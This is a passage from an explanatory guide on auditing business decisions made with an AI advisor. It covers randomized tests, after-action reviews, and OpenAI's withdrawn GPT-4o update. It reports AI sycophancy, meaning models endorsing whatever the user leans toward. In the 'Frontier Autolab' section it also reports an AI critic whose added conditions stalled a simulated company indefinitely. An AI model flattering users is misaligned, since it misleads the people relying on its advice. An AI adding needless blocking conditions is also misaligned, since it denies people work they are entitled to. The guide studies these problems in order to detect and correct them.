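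R is the launch's sales as a percentage of its original target. S is the share of the manager's earlier launches that the manager rated as successes, written down before this launch began. E is the number of those earlier launches. The auditor expresses S and E in standard deviations from the average. A is 1 if the manager consulted the advisor and 0 otherwise. The controls include product category, price and year, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained.

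For launches without the advisor, a negative β₁ meets the weaker test and a negative β₃ meets the stronger one. The coefficients β₅ and β₇ show how much each pattern changes when managers use the advisor. For example, β₁ could be −2, β₃ −1, β₅ −4 and β₇ −3. If two managers have average experience and one rates their own record one standard deviation higher, that manager's launch sells 2 percentage points less of its target than the other's without the advisor, and 6 points less with it. If both managers have one standard deviation more experience than average, the difference is 3 points without the advisor and 10 points with it.

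A firm this size could detect only a very large effect. If results typically vary by 40 points and managers use the advisor for half the launches, the firm would need about 3,100 launches to reliably detect a β₅ of −4, which would take more than 50 years. Detecting a β₅ of −16 would take a little over three years.

Statisticians often give each manager a separate baseline, comparing the manager only with his or her own average. This can create the pattern the test is meant to detect. Suppose a manager hits three targets out of six by luck. If the three hits come first, only misses are left, and vice versa, so a good past will seem to cause a poor future. Zollo reported the main results without separate baselines for each bank, but did so for a different reason, which was that they could absorb part of the effect being studied.

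### Two ways the comparison can go wrong

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as when the lucky manager among ten equally able ones fell back to hitting half the targets. Suppose the firm gives the advisor to the three of those ten with the worst results over six launches, who will typically have hit a little under 30 percent of their targets. The next year they will hit about 50 percent even without any help from the advisor, but the advisor will seem to have caused the improvement. If the firm gave it to the three best managers instead, the advisor would seem to have made their results worse.

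The other error comes from managers choosing when to ask for help. Suppose the firm has 20 hard launches, which hit their targets 30 percent of the time, and 40 easier ones, which hit them 60 percent of the time. Managers consult the advisor on all the hard launches and 10 of the easier ones, and its advice has no effect.

| | Hard launches | Easier launches | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
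| With the advisor | 20 | 10 | 12 | 40% |
| Without the advisor | 0 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The advisor appears to lower the firm's results by 20 percentage points. Comparing launches with similar pre-chat forecasts removes some of the error in this estimate, but a manager may sense that a launch is difficult without lowering the forecast.

Zollo's tests could have the same problem. If the firm gives its hardest launches to the managers with the best reputations, those managers will think highly of their records and do worse on the next launch because it is harder, even if they have learned nothing false.

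### Letting a lottery decide who gets advice

Assigning the advisor to launches at random largely removes both errors. After a manager registers a plan and enters a first forecast, the system randomly assigns the launch to the usual process or to one without AI. Hard launches and unlucky managers will then tend to be spread evenly across the two groups. The assignment must come after registration, or managers could hold back a plan until they got the group they wanted.

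Managers may accept a delay more readily than a ban. Everyone can eventually consult the advisor, but half the managers must first settle the plan with colleagues and enter a second forecast. The firm can then compare their second forecasts with those of managers who have already used the advisor. If confidence rises equally in both groups, the rise came from working on the plans, not from the advisor. The firm can do the same for reviews by having half the managers write down why a launch missed before they ask the advisor.

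Confidence is much quicker to study than sales. If the change in confidence typically varies by 20 points between launches, about 28 launches in each group are enough to reliably detect a 15-point effect, and one year would provide that many.

Some managers will use the advisor when they aren't supposed to. The auditor should still count their launches in the group the lottery assigned, because the managers who break the rule may be those with the most troubled launches. Counting them this way makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of the no-AI group uses the advisor anyway, a true difference of 30 points will look like 24, and the firm will need about 50% more launches to detect it.

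A lottery between launches also can't measure effects that managers carry over from one launch to the next. Someone who has relied on the advisor for three years won't return to their old habits for one launch without it. To measure a lasting effect, the firm would have to assign whole teams to work with or without the advisor for years, and it probably has too few teams for that.

### How many failures the firm needs

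In the earlier example of explained-away misses, managers held 50 percent of misses against the routine without the advisor's help and 20 percent with it. To detect a difference between two such shares, p₁ and p₂, by the usual statistical standard, the firm needs about this many misses in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent chance of detection. For 50 and 20 percent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.09, or about 36. The firm has 30 misses a year to divide between the two groups.

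| Share of misses held against the routine | Misses needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% without the advisor, 20% with it | 36 | About two and a half years |
| 50% without the advisor, 30% with it | 90 | 6 years |
| 50% without the advisor, 40% with it | 384 | More than 25 years |

Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the time, with everything else equal, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. These times also assume that both groups have the same number of misses. If only one miss in five belongs to the group without the advisor, even the 30-point difference takes a little over four years to detect. Misses that share a manager or a bad season add less information than unrelated ones, so the real times are longer.

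Any firm will change over 25 years, and its advisor will change within two. A firm that finds no significant difference after the first year has therefore learned very little about whether the advisor is harmless, and shouldn't report that it has passed the test.

### Decisions too rare to count

The firm might buy a supplier or build a factory once every four years. Ten such decisions would take 40 years, so an auditor has to examine how managers made each one.

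Most of the questions have definite answers. Did the manager enter a forecast before opening the chat? Does the file list the rejected alternative's costs and benefits, rather than just dismissing it in a sentence? Did the advisor keep its objections when the manager repeated a point without new facts? Did anyone who opposed the purchase see the advice before the vote? A "no" to any of these can reveal a weakness that the firm can correct before its next big decision, however this one turns out.

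The firm can also make several forecasts for each decision. For a factory, managers can predict the opening date, the construction cost, the number of staff and the output after six months. At the forestry company, Huikku and Lukka found that managers paid more attention to such early operating figures than to recalculated estimates of a project's total return, because the estimates still depended on guesses about later years. The early forecasts aren't independent, since one delay can spoil several of them. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.3, twelve forecasts contain about as much information as three independent ones, which is still more than a single verdict on whether the factory was a good idea.

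People learn to pass process checks by filling in the forms without seriously considering alternatives. A manager can write a weak alternative just to reject it, or ask the advisor to invent one. The auditor should therefore read a few complete files, including the conversations with the advisor, and ask someone who argued against the decision whether the record represents their reasons fairly.

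## How to run an after-action review when AI helped make the decision

A decision record preserves what the launch firm's managers expected, but someone still has to compare it with the sales figures and work out what to do differently. Many organizations do this in an after-action review, a method that began in the military. According to the U.S. Army's *The Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the participants work through four questions:

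1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What actually happened?
3. What was right or wrong with what happened?
4. How should we do the task differently next time?

The review can be simple. In the Army's example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post during an exercise. Its members use pinecones to represent themselves, go through the fight from start to finish, and decide what to correct before the exercise continues.

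In an Army after-action review, a facilitator asks open-ended questions and collects views from people at different levels, including the soldiers who played the enemy. Observers keep notes with times, places and names. The Army tells leaders to avoid a critique, because a critique gives only one viewpoint and discourages candid discussion. At the end, the unit names who is responsible for each change.

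The launch firm can borrow most of this, but it has no written performance standard for a launch plan, as the Army has for each task. Its results also take six months to arrive, while the Army holds its review during the exercise or right after it. Finally, the firm used an AI model to help make its decision, and the model may have influenced both the plan and the manager's explanation of its results.

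### What the evidence on reviews covers

After-action reviews usually improve performance in experiments. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) cites two meta-analyses. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that people and teams who held reviews outperformed those who didn't by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Keiser and Arthur (2020) pooled 61 studies and found a difference of 0.79.

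Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report a 25 percent improvement, which matches a gain of 25 percentile points. The average participant with a review did about as well as someone at the 75th percentile without one. The launch firm therefore shouldn't expect 25 percent more hits. The average effect also fell to 0.54 when Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left out three unusually large results.

Most of these studies were about training. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, 40 of the 46 samples involved simulated tasks, and the typical review lasted 18 minutes. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's findings for child-welfare agencies, calls for more research in workplaces. A trainee in a simulator gets a score within minutes and soon tries the same task again, whereas a launch manager gets one noisy result after six months and then moves on to a different product.

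It's also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Muñoz and colleagues trained 84 students to escape from a burning building in a computer simulation, and half of them reviewed their performance after each practice session. About 12 weeks later, the students who had done reviews had lost slightly more of their skill and regained it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was small, so a modest lasting benefit is still possible. An earlier study of anesthetists, which Muñoz and colleagues cite, found a gain of 3.5 percent after six to nine months.

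For the launch firm, the main gap in this research is that a better score is poor evidence that people have correctly explained an ambiguous result. A group that agrees on a wrong explanation may well trust it more than a single manager would have, so a review could strengthen superstitious learning.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

People usually examine their failures but not their successes. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether they would learn more by examining both. The study compared two companies of an elite Israeli army unit during a navigation course, in which each soldier memorized a route and then had to find about five points along it without a map. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with each soldier. Commanders in one company asked only about failures, as usual, while those in the other also asked about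 successes.

The researchers also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure, and counted the causes each soldier gave.

| | Causes given for a failure | Causes given for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed failures and successes: before | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Reviewed failures and successes: a week later | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Reviewed failures only: before | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Reviewed failures only: a week later | 6.7 | 4.0 |

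When the second company later began reviewing successes too, its soldiers' explanations of success grew from 4.0 causes to 7.1.

Over three exercises, navigation scores rose 30 points (from 46 to 76) in the company that reviewed both and 17 points (from 54 to 71) in the other. The difference between these gains is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only two companies took part, and the one that improved more started lower, so some of its extra gain could be regression to the mean. The final five-point gap is also small compared with the differences between individual soldiers.

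The results support reviewing successes, though not very strongly. A long list of causes isn't necessarily accurate, and an AI model can produce seven causes for a successful launch in a few seconds. The soldiers could also tell exactly which points they had reached. Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, although they expect the findings to apply to matters of judgment if people get clear feedback.

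### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing to what the reviewer knows about the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

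The physician faced the same odds both times, and they favored operating. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the man would live an average of 13.8 more years with surgery (92 percent of 15) and ten without it.

Many of the students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. In a replication with 692 people, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each person only one version. The ratings differed by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64. Just telling reviewers to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to work.

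Results are sometimes fair evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can reasonably lower our opinion of a decision when we don't know what the decision maker knew. The launch firm has less need to use outcomes this way because its decision record shows what the decision maker knew. Reviewers can also use repeated results to estimate how often similar decisions succeed, and the firm's 60 launches a year make this possible.

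Successes can also mislead reviewers when they are near misses, meaning that chance helped prevent a failure. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count near misses as successes, so they feel safer and take more risk. A product that reached its sales target only because a competitor ran out of stock is a near miss, but the manager will probably remember it as a good launch.

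The procedure below adapts the Army's review to these problems and to decisions made with an AI advisor. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Keiser and Arthur found that loosely structured reviews can work as well as highly structured ones, so the firm should keep a step only if it prevents a particular error.

### Draw the cases by lottery

Each year the firm randomly picks six launches that hit their original targets and six that missed. If managers chose the cases, they would probably pick famous disasters and successes that reflect well on them.

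A firm that reviews only failures can also mistake a common practice for a cause of failure. Suppose 20 of the year's 30 failures opened with a deep discount, and so did 20 of its 30 successes. Discounts made no visible difference, but reviewers who see only the failures might conclude that discounts are dangerous.

The firm can still review an important failure that the lottery didn't select, but it should leave that case out when counting how often something happens, because it chose the case for its result.

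### Write explanations separately

Before the meeting, the facilitator sends everyone the original forecast, the plan and the sales figures. Each person then writes down what they think caused the result, how sure they are, and what evidence would change their mind. Nobody sees an AI summary or a colleague's answer until everyone has finished. The California Cadet Corps' *How to Conduct an AAR*, training material for a youth program, includes a shorter version, giving participants a couple of minutes to think and write before anyone speaks.

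Reading an AI summary first can make a group less likely to name the real cause. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of identifying it. If they work independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of them will name it. If they first read an AI summary that is right half the time, and all adopt its explanation, that chance falls to 50 percent, even though the AI is more accurate than any one of them. In both cases, the group still has to recognize the right answer once someone has written it down.

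Two people from another department should also rate the decision without knowing how the launch turned out. They read the plan and the record as they stood on the day of approval, and say whether they would have approved it. If they rate the year's hits and misses about equally, while the people who know the results rate the hits much higher, outcome bias is a likely reason for the difference.

### Read the saved conversation

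The reviewers then read the saved chat between the manager and the advisor, which is the best record of how the advice developed. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews worked better when they included objective records of the event.

The reviewers should mark where each fact entered the conversation and who supplied it. For example, the manager might begin by writing that a large retailer is enthusiastic. The advisor warns that the price is high, the manager replies that customers will pay for quality, and the advisor's final summary leaves out the price. The manager's confidence rises from 65 to 80 percent during the chat. If the reviewers can't find new evidence to justify the increase, the manager was probably getting reassurance.

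Asking the advisor now why it endorsed the plan is no substitute for reading the chat. The advisor would compose a new answer from whatever information it has at that point, which may include the sales figures and the manager's current explanation.

Managers may find this step uncomfortable, because colleagues will see their half-formed ideas. The facilitator should explain that the purpose is to learn how the advice affected the decision, and should keep the transcript out of performance evaluations. Otherwise, managers will probably move their most candid conversations to a private account.

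### Reverse the manager's leaning

Next, the reviewers use mirrored prompts to find out what the advisor would have said if the manager had leaned the other way. They reverse only the preference in the manager's original message and send each version several times, taking the same precautions as in the firm's tests of past decisions.

Suppose the manager had favored a deep opening discount. The advisor recommends the discount in nine of ten trials when the user favors it, and in three of ten when the user opposes it. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 50 tests, so the original endorsement probably depended on the manager's preference. If the counts were instead nine and eight, the manager would probably have received the same advice either way, though that advice could still have been wrong.

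If the firm no longer has access to the model version the manager used, this step tests only the current one. The step also can't show that different advice would have changed the decision. To judge that, the reviewers have to look at what the manager intended before the chat.

### Look for luck in the successes

Reviewers should use the same list of outside causes for every launch, whether it succeeded or failed. The list might include competitors' stock, unusual weather, a retailer's own promotion and changes in shipping costs. Reviewers then estimate how many units each cause added or removed.

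Suppose a product sold 10,400 units against a target of 10,000, but the main competitor was out of stock for the last two weeks. The product sold 1,700 units in those weeks instead of the expected 800. Without the extra 900 units, it would have sold 9,500 and missed the target. If normal sales in those weeks would have been 1,300, it would have sold 10,000 and just reached the target. The reviewers should report the range of 9,500 to 10,000 instead of choosing the number that suits their explanation.

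The launch stays in the record as a hit, because the firm shouldn't change targets or results afterward. But the reviewers label it a possible near miss, and nobody cites it as proof that the discount worked. The reviewers treat misses the same way, since a launch that sold 9,600 units during a strike that reduced its sales by about 700 may have followed a good plan.

### Have an outsider write the lesson

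The launch team can lead its own discussion. Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews were more effective when the team led them, although reviews of one person's performance worked better when an expert led them. But the person who writes the lesson should gain nothing from either explanation, and shouldn't be the manager, the manager's boss or whoever selected the AI advisor.

The writer needs to know the business well. When the Army can't find an observer with both rank and relevant experience, it prefers experience.

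For the deep-discount launches described earlier, the lesson might read: "Deep opening discounts preceded hits in two of three launches. The main competitor was out of stock both times. The service department thinks the discounts attracted customers who later returned the product." The writer also records who will act on the lesson and when the firm will check it again. If the reviewers can't tell what caused the result, the writer should record that too.

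The writer also searches for earlier reviews with the same lesson. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before, and realized the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again. If the firm has written down a lesson three times, the people planning launches probably aren't seeing it or have no reason to follow it. Under the U.S. Army's current guidance, described in its *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), follow-up is part of the review and includes immediate retraining and changes to standard procedures.

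### When the same AI drafts the review

A busy manager may prefer to have the advisor draft the whole review, but there is little research to guide that choice. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 113 after-action reviews from 91 studies and found little guidance on how best to use technology in them. Technology helped people perform the task in 92 percent of the reviews and provided feedback on it in 52 percent. An AI model that drafts the lesson also does the interpreting, which a video of an exercise leaves to the people in the review.

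The advisor may already have the manager's explanation from earlier chats and build the draft around it. The draft can also easily leave out the advisor's own advice as a possible cause, even if the advisor has no motive to protect itself. A manager who asks "Why did this launch miss?" is asking about the launch, so the answer will probably cover prices and retailers and leave out the chat in which the advisor withdrew its objection.

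A draft can also hide disagreement. If three people blame the price, one blames the competitor and one doesn't know, the draft might list "pricing and competitive pressures" as the cause of the miss. Everyone can accept that explanation, but it doesn't help the next manager decide what to change. People who receive a finished draft also tend to correct its details and may never question its main explanation.

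The firm can check whether the advisor is favoring the manager's explanation by asking for two drafts from the same files, one after telling the advisor that price was to blame and one after telling it that distribution was. If each draft confirms the explanation the advisor was given, neither draft is evidence for its explanation. A different company's model won't be influenced by the earlier chats, but it may also favor whatever explanation the manager gives it.

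The advisor can still save the reviewers time by collecting the files and arranging events by date, with a link to each source, while a person checks a sample. Once everyone has submitted an explanation, the advisor can suggest causes that nobody listed. The reviewers should then look for evidence of those causes just as they would for their own.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it. OpenAI's decision was about releasing an AI model, whereas the launch firm made its decision with AI advice. But OpenAI relied partly on users' approval, which agreeable answers can win.

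OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on May 2, it said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

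Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Evidence | What it suggested | Could it have revealed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results | They didn't cover sycophancy well enough |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Hardly, since users may like agreement |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Partly, but their main concern was tone and style |
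| Sycophancy test in the release process | OpenAI had none | Yes |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The company therefore had to choose between favorable measurements and a few testers' doubts. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

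Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

A tester would probably have caught the fault most directly by reversing the user's leaning. The tester could have told the new model about a plan to quit a job, then described a plan to stay in a separate conversation. Praise for both plans would have been a warning. Since almost all models favor the user's view somewhat, the tester would have needed to compare the new version with the old one, using many such pairs.

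Looking for other causes of a success would have taken less work. Someone could have asked why users might like the update even if its answers were no better, and flattery is an obvious possibility. This would have shown that the user trial couldn't settle whether the answers were better, though not that the model was sycophantic.

Drawing cases for review by lottery might have helped even earlier. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and reviewing one that went well might have revealed that the release process had no test for a risk the staff were already discussing. Separate written explanations would probably have made less difference, because the company knew about the testers' doubts and went ahead anyway.

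### How hindsight changes the case

The testers' remark that the model felt slightly off may have been a much less clear warning at the time than it seems in hindsight, because testers could have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI gave no figures on such false alarms in either account.

Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 20 has a serious fault. Testers express doubts about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 40 faulty ones and 285 sound ones, so only about one doubt in eight would point to a serious fault. A company that stopped every update its testers doubted would hold back almost a third of its releases. But it could reasonably run an extra test on each of those updates, especially when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

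Reviewing successful updates as well would show the company how often testers had expressed doubts about updates that then succeeded. If it reviewed only failures, it would find that testers had often expressed doubts beforehand, and might conclude that their doubts were more reliable than they are.

OpenAI also wrote both accounts of its own decision after it knew the result and while facing public criticism. An outsider with access to the testers' original notes might have weighed the causes differently. It is easier to fairly criticize OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy than for overruling the testers, because OpenAI knew about the risk before the release and Sharma and colleagues had described ways to measure it in a 2023 paper.

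## What to change when a test finds a problem

The launch firm can't retrain its advisor, but it can change what managers tell the advisor, which answers people check, and who else gets to object. Each change suits a different finding and has a drawback.

### When answers follow the manager's leaning

If mirrored prompts show the advisor following the manager, the simplest correction is for the manager to ask the question without stating a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, and turned each into ten statements making or denying the same claim. AI graders scored three models' replies for sycophancy, which was close to zero for the questions and 24 percentage points higher for the statements.

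The researchers then tried several ways of handling the statements. The percentages below follow from their statistical estimates.

| Correction | Reduction in the odds of a more sycophantic score |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Have the model rewrite the statement as a question before answering | 62% |
| Have a separate model rewrite it and pass on only the question | 81% |

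In a related test, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Part of the benefit of rewriting is almost automatic, because a model can't tailor its answer to a view that isn't in the prompt. The study used single exchanges and didn't test whether the answers became more accurate.

Rephrasing a statement as a question isn't enough if the message still reveals the manager's preference. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday choices. Adding "I've settled on" one option before an otherwise neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't help either. Sentences ending with "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than those ending with "right?", though some of that gap may be logical, because either option could "maybe" be the better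 one.

*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), on AI advice in dementia care, recommends asking the AI what considerations apply to a measure instead of announcing the measure and asking how to proceed. A launch manager could likewise list three opening prices in random order, without naming who proposed them, and ask what evidence would favor each.

Hiding a manager's opinion from the model has a drawback, because managers are often right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on factual questions accompanied by a correct opinion, a wrong one or none. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the wrong one. The most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to "we" and asked what "we" think, which cut accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. Some models may have taken this as a request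 to repeat the group's answer, but managers do often write "we".

The firm can still use most of what managers know if they give the advisor facts instead of conclusions. "The largest retailer has ordered 3,000 units" helps the advisor more than "we expect a hit" and gives it less to agree with. Managers first enter their forecasts in the decision record, where the advisor can't see them.

### What training managers achieved

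Teaching people to write better prompts may change the advisor's answers without improving decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items in survival scenarios, discuss their rankings with GPT-4o, and rank the items again. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 got general prompting tips, and the other 32 learned to leave out their assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

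The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank. The odds fell by about three-quarters relative to the change in the other group, with a plausible range of 27 to 91 percent. But users' wrong items still appeared in the advice about as often as before, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Regression to the mean may also explain some of the improvement, because on a related measure, rankings were copied more closely in the specific-training group before the training.

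Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse whatever is prominent in a conversation, even if it has no tendency to please. If so, a form that keeps the manager's conclusion out of the chat should work better than training managers to remember to leave it out. The experiment didn't test such a form. It also can't show how training compares with no training, because both groups received some.

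### When nobody checks the welcome answers

If the firm's error log comes mostly from advice that managers disliked, the firm should check a random sample of all advice. When every answer is equally likely to be checked, an AI advisor can't avoid checks by agreeing, which removes the reward for agreement in Cheng and Reshidi's model. The incentive to exaggerate remains, though, and they prove that no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the developer's best policy.

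The firm can check large launches more often than small ones, as long as it sets the rates before anyone sees the answer. Managers can also keep checking advice that worries them, but those checks belong in a separate log.

Suppose the advisor gives 600 pieces of advice a year and the firm checks 120 at random. If 24 are wrong, the error rate is 20 percent, with a plausible range of 14 to 28 percent. The checker also notes whether each error leaned toward the manager's view or away from it. Suppose 18 leaned toward it and six away. If errors were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 44. At two hours each, the checks take 240 hours a year.

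### When disagreement has disappeared

If managers' private forecasts have converged without becoming more accurate, the firm needs a way to challenge its plans. It could tell an AI model to object, assign a person to play devil's advocate, or bring in someone who really disagrees.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared two kinds of human dissenter, the sincere one and the assigned devil's advocate. In the first experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury in what they thought were groups of four, but the other members' messages were scripted. In some groups, one of these members argued for a much higher sum. The arguments were identical, but were presented either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter. Afterwards, people who had faced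 the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the advocate believes the assigned argument. After groups discussed a management problem, participants who had heard a sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate had no such effect, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument, so assigning the role seems to have been enough to weaken the objection.

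Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone decided correctly, but research on how groups look for information suggests the same conclusion. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly evidence for their favored option. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that disagreement improved decisions when members could identify the right choice only by pooling what they knew.

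Devil's advocates can be useful. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk in which people exposed to one made better judgments than people who weren't. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups persisted less with losing investments when they both disagreed from the start and used a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may therefore work best when added to real disagreement.

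An AI model can object without risking a friendship or a promotion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that human devil's advocates struggle to argue points they don't believe, and cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate could improve group decisions under the right conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues added AI counterarguments to discussions in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Among the 48 participants, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. But the study didn't measure whether the decisions were better, and people also tend to be satisfied with advisors that agree with them.

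The firm shouldn't use the AI to pass on a junior employee's objections anonymously. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried this with 96 people in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). The juniors participated more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied.

Nobody seems to have compared all three kinds of objector in one experiment. The evidence so far suggests that the launch firm should first look for a person who disagrees. It can use its decision record to find the colleague whose private forecast is furthest from the manager's, and invite that colleague to explain it. If every forecast is similar, someone can write a memo on why the plan is wrong. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Nemeth, describes an investment firm whose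 staff spend several days on such a memo before buying a stock.

### When the AI looks only for support

An AI model asked to investigate a plan may look mainly for evidence that fits its first guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three. The task resembles the one in which GPT-5.1 chose number examples for human users, except that here the model had to find the rule. Models found the rule more often if they tested more sets that their own guess ruled out.

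The researchers tried two instructions developed for people, one to test a case opposite to the last in some respect and the other to look for two complementary rules at once. Among six models that reason at length before answering, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. Among five that answer directly, testing opposites raised it from 19 to 25 percent, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13 percent.

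The firm could instruct an advisor that blames price for a missed target to search the firm's files for overpriced launches that hit their targets. This instruction is easy to add, but the firm should test it on its own advisor.

### What objections by rule cost

Required objections take time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocates with a method in which groups also argue for a rival plan. The groups with devil's advocates made better assumptions but took longer to finish.

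A simulation in *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) suggests how long delay could last. AI models played every role in a company that had to choose its business in nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In one of four runs, a critic set numerical conditions for each project, such as stopping if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed a problem. The board adopted every condition, and after fifty simulated years the company had run many pilots but never built a product. It still had the highest average score over the historical periods, partly because the scoring rewarded caution.

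This was a single run, and the model that played the company also judged it, so it shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is typical. Ghosh recommends weighing the downsides of inaction when setting up a critic. In another run, the records credited dissenters who proved right in eight periods but didn't count those who proved wrong, so the launch firm should count both.

Suppose an AI objector finds a serious fault in 27 of the 30 launches that would miss and 24 of the 30 that would hit. Launches that draw an objection then miss 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent rate for all launches. If each objection takes three days to answer, the firm spends 153 days a year answering them, including 72 days on launches that would have succeeded. Managers would soon stop reading the objections, including the one about a retailer's order that the plan counts twice.

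The firm could limit the objector to its most serious point, require evidence from the files, and set a deadline for someone to answer. It should also let the objector report that it found nothing serious.

### How to tell whether a correction worked

Once a form removes the manager's leaning, mirrored prompts sent through it will produce a perfect result, because both versions reach the advisor as the same text. The tester should also score real conversations, where managers may reveal their view in a later message.

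Changing the test's wording can make the advisor seem improved when only the test has changed. In Parikh's study, adding "right?" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement by 2, 19 or 51 points, depending on which neutral question it was compared with. The firm should test the advisor with and without the correction on the same wordings, including some new ones. Parikh warns that a model trained against one phrasing can appear fixed but still agree too readily when the phrasing changes.

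The training experiment shows that checking for a change in the advisor's answers is only a first step. The firm should introduce one correction at a time, on randomly chosen launches, and compare the managers' forecasts with the results.

| Correction | Sign that it helps | Sign that it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the manager's leaning | Forecasts made after the advice have better Brier scores | Answers miss facts that managers used to supply |
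| Random checks | Errors toward the manager's view become rarer | Bold errors away from it become more common |
| A colleague who disagrees | Plans change before approval, and forecasts improve | Approvals take longer and nothing changes |
| An AI told to object | Plans it objects to miss more often than the rest | Nearly every plan draws an objection |

### When removing the advisor would lose too much

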